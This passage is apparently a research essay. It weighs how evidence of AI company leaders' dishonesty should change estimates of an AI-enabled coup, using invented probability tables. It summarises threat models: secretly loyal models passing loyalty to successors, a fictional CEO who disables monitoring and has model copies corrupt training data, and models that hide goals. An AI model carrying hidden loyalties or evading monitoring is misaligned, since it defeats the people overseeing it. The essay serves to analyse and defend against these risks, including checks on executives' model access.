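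The excluded Journal article is a good test of this approach, because lawyers at Sutskever's deposition asked him about two of its statements. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a moment when the board's make-up would allow it to replace Altman. He denied that he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, and said he hadn't expected strong feelings either way. He also said he had never spoken to the reporter, so somebody else must have described his thoughts to her. If his testimony is right, the article reported his intentions accurately but not his expectations, so an assessor would have been mistaken either to ignore it or to believe all of it.

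## From dishonesty to the risk of a seizure of power

Suppose a director has traced the sources, discounted the rivals and raised her estimate that a leader often deceives colleagues from 20% to 50%. She still doesn't know whether he would use AI to take control of a country. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. The leader deceives people when it pays.
2. People who do so are likelier than others to seize power if they get the chance.
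3. Advanced AI could give the head of an AI company that chance.
4. The checks that would normally stop him might fail.

The premises about AI and about checks don't depend on anyone's honesty. If they are true, the post is dangerous whoever holds it.

### How AI could give one person the chance

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let a leader do without other people's help. AI systems that obey one person could replace staff, officials and eventually soldiers. A chief executive could also order his company's AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass on that loyalty until an army was using such models. Or a few executives could keep the best models for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. The plotters might not need to control a whole army,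 because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

Some of this is already possible on a small scale. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until they can act on it. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) argues that the strong hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models reduce the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. However, disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it.

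In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Alex Kastner describes a fictional chief executive who does so. The executive has private, unlogged use of a model that never refuses a request, and he asks it how to plant a secret loyalty in its successor. He collects administrator permissions for a month, then tells a few compliant security staff that he is investigating spies. The plan works partly because they believe him and give him the rest of the access he needs. With the monitoring switched off, copies of the model corrupt the successor's training data.

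Kastner has to assume that AI developers can give models the goals they want, that nobody else can detect those goals, that one company is far ahead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. Kastner leaves readers to judge how doubtful the last assumption is. The project's staff guess that the probability of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator is between 2% and 20%, provided AI systems don't themselves take over.

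Critics think the chance to seize power may never come. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the scenario thought a chief executive was very unlikely to succeed to begin with, and doubted, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation of politics and social media could make success more than about ten times as likely. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar lists other reasons for doubt: AI may not become capable enough, competitors may stay close behind, and voters, officials and journalists will fight to keep the power they have. A would-be dictator may also fear that the AI would turn on him. Kastner makes the similar point that a coup by a man with loyal AI would look just like a coup by an AI that was using him.

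The checks are uncertain too. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a leader trying to seize power could remove many safeguards, but not those that other people control, such as government oversight. Kastner thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent secret loyalties more easily than it could prevent AI from developing bad goals by accident. But 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight could make it easier for officials to seize power, and a commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* feared that politicians who worried about a coup would install their own allies at the AI companies.

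Nobody can put a reliable probability on any of this, but Davidson and his co-authors describe a mechanism that doesn't break any known technical limit, so it is reasonable to ask what a leader would do if the chance arose.

### Whether people who deceive are likelier to seize power

The public record can be used to test whether leaders deceive others when it is to their advantage, though for Altman the answer depends on about three independent sources. Even a clear answer would only cover ordinary stakes, such as a board seat or a safety review. There is much less evidence on whether a leader who deceives in those situations would also seize power, because nobody has studied company leaders who had the chance to take over a country.

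Hadshar considers it quite likely that people willing to seize power would have other bad traits. That is plausible, but a director needs to know what share of deceptive people would seize power. That share can't be worked out from Hadshar's claim, which, like the list of famous frauds, covers only the culprits. Hardly anyone who lies about money robs a bank, even though most bank robbers have probably lied about money at some point.

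Two better arguments support a link. First, the study of executives' police records suggests that disregard for rules carries over between settings. Second, taking power secretly requires a lot of lying. Kastner's chief executive has to mislead engineers, directors and government officials for years, and someone who finds lying painful would be more likely to give up or confess.

On the other hand, Kastner's character isn't a crook. He wants to cure cancer, expects the government to ruin everything, and likes being in control. A person who had never lied to a colleague could reason the same way, and might do more harm because people would trust them. A reputation for dishonesty can even make it harder to seize power. In the story, rival chief executives distrust him and demand an audit of his models, though officials dismiss this as envy.

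How strongly dishonesty predicts a seizure of power also depends on the kind of deception. Altman has said that he used to avoid conflict by trying to please people, and someone who tells two researchers what each wants to hear may not want power. Misleading one director in order to remove another, as Helen Toner alleges he did, would be a better predictor because its purpose would be to gain control. An assessor who treats every attempt to please as a sign of wanting power will overestimate the link.

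### What the numbers look like

This example uses invented figures and describes no real leader. Among 10,000 leaders, 20% often deceive colleagues when it serves them. One percent of the 10,000 would try to seize power if AI gave them the chance, and 60% of that 1% also often deceive colleagues when it serves them.

So 2,000 leaders have the trait, and 60 of them (3%) would try to seize power. Of the 8,000 without it, 40 (0.5%) would try. If the director thinks there is a 20% chance that her chief executive has the trait, her estimate of the chance that he would try is 1%. If testimony raises her belief to 50%, the estimate rises to 1.75% (half of 3% plus half of 0.5%), and if she becomes nearly certain, it rises only to about 3%.

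The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Belief in the trait: 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 1.75% | 3% |
| 90% of those who would try have the trait | 1% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Only 20% of them have it, as in the whole group | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% of all leaders would try | 0.1% | 0.175% | 0.3% |
| 10% of all leaders would try | 10% | 17.5% | 30% |

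The most important assumption is the share of all leaders who would try to seize power. Sensible people could easily disagree about that share by a factor of ten or more, and the AI Futures Project's staff already differ by that much on a related question. Testimony can at most triple the director's estimate. Even if every leader who would try had the trait, being certain that a leader has it would only multiply the estimate by five, because a fifth of all leaders have it.

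Testimony also matters less if dishonesty is common. If half of all leaders were dishonest, and 60% of those who would try to seize power were still dishonest, the chance of an attempt would be 1.2% for a dishonest leader and 0.8% for any other. The director would learn almost nothing about this risk from finding out that her chief executive was dishonest.

The simple version leaves out that dishonesty also weakens the checks on a leader. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI gives the leader an opening. If he tries to seize power, the checks fail 30% of the time against an ordinary leader and 60% of the time against a deceiver, whose overseers find out too late. The total risk is then about 1 in 2,100 if the director puts the chance that the leader is a deceiver at 20%, and about 1 in 1,000 at 50%, so the same testimony now roughly doubles the risk.

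### When a small rise deserves action

One in 1,000 is a small probability, but hundreds of millions of people could lose their say in government, possibly permanently. Whether a rise of this size deserves a response depends on how much risk the response removes and what drawbacks it has.

The director could dismiss the chief executive, add a check on whoever holds the job, or do both. If she dismisses him and his successor is an average leader, the chance of an attempt falls from 1.75% to 1%. If she keeps him and adds a check that would stop half of all attempts, such as a record of his use of the company's models that he can't switch off, the chance of a successful attempt falls from 1.75% to about 0.9%. The check also works if the accusers were wrong or the successor turns out to be worse. On these figures, dismissal is better than the check only if she is more than 60% sure that he has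 the trait.

A company needs little testimony about its leaders' honesty to justify checks that are easy to adopt. It can require two people to approve changes to its monitoring, and give its chief executive no more access than the job requires, even if everyone trusts him. Davidson and his co-authors add that leaders may think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so a check could also reduce the number who try.

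Expensive or risky measures need more care. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that if rule by a human were only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI, a human takeover that ended the AI race might be the lesser evil. The reply was that many measures, including audits for hidden goals, protect against both kinds of takeover. This is true of audits, but each of the other measures has to be checked.

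### Character, institutions or trust in safety claims

People who focus on leaders' character point out that most safeguards depend on information from the person they are supposed to restrain. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of the company's next model before release, when outsiders may not know it exists. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Where a leader can overrule the safety staff and control what the board hears, the formal safeguards depend on that leader's character. Shareholders also can't vote out Musk or Zuckerberg.

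Others think the argument about character is a distraction, because anyone leading an AI company would face the same temptations. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on sabotage of AI models, recommends particular scrutiny of executives because a sudden jump in capability could bring "unprecedented temptation or pressure". It doesn't limit this scrutiny to dishonest executives. Amodei wrote in a January essay, "I think the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny," as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz took the same essay to mean that nobody in the AI race could be trusted to slow it down. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, under four very different leaders, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Leaders also change, as Google DeepMind's did in August, and a good institution can outlast them.

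This is a strong case for building checks that work against anyone, but a weaker one for ignoring character, because people respond differently to the same temptation. Anthropic's founders accepted limits on their control that Musk did not accept at SpaceX. If only the position mattered, the chance of an attempt in the example would be 1% with or without the trait, and there is no evidence for that either.

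A third view is that candour matters mainly because it determines whether outsiders can believe what a company says about safety. This view doesn't depend on a theory about dictators. In another example with invented figures, a leader with the trait would misreport an alarming test result 30% of the time, and other leaders would do so 5% of the time. If testimony raises the probability that a leader has the trait from 20% to 50%, the chance of a false report rises from 10% to 17.5%. That increase is ten times the increase in the chance of an attempted power grab from the same testimony.

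This view also has the best evidence behind it, since most of the complaints about these leaders concern what they told directors, employees, investors or officials. For example, Anthropic's mistaken letter to Congress about its models' break-ins misinformed people who were deciding how to respond, whether or not the company believed what it wrote. A false safety report could do great harm even if everyone at the company would oppose a coup. It could also hide the early stages of a coup, so a regulator who checks safety claims is guarding against both dangers.

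### How assessors treat leaders now

The Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Four cover governance: the company's structure and mandate, how openly it publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how it has treated people who reported problems. None is specifically about whether leaders tell the truth. In July 2026 Anthropic received a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

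Leaders' honesty can still affect the grades, because the seven outside reviewers choose their own weights. The reviewers concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' conduct in business and on legislation, which made their commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". But a gap between a leader's speeches and his company's lobbying is much easier to document than a lie to a board member.

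The reviewers rely on the companies to be candid. The grades are based largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The companies are also sent a survey, which xAI did not return. One reviewer founded Encode, whose staff have publicly criticised Anthropic, so not all the reviewers are detached from the disputes.

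Companies' own safety frameworks are mainly about models. Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, and Meta has described the threats its framework covers in more detail, but none of the additions the institute highlights concerns a chief executive misusing a model. *AI Integrity* is unusual in naming executives as a threat, but it treats them as a group and does not compare their records.

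Embedded evaluators could make checks that an index based on published documents can't. METR's staff at Anthropic have much the same access as employees, so they could compare what Amodei tells the public about a model with what the researchers wrote at the time.

If assessors gave testimony formal weight, OpenAI's grade would probably fall the most and Google DeepMind's would hardly change, so the index would partly measure which companies had been sued. To avoid this, assessors could mark a company's conduct as "not known" when there is little evidence, instead of treating it as good, and lower the grade of any company that still binds former staff to silence.

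Evidence that a company's leaders were dishonest would affect how much an assessor trusts the company's own claims more than it would affect any estimate of the risk of a coup. An assessor who took Mira Murati's account of the safety review seriously might accept OpenAI's survey answers about internal reviews only after seeing the records. But if assessors gave weight to such accounts, rivals would have a new reason to supply accusations.
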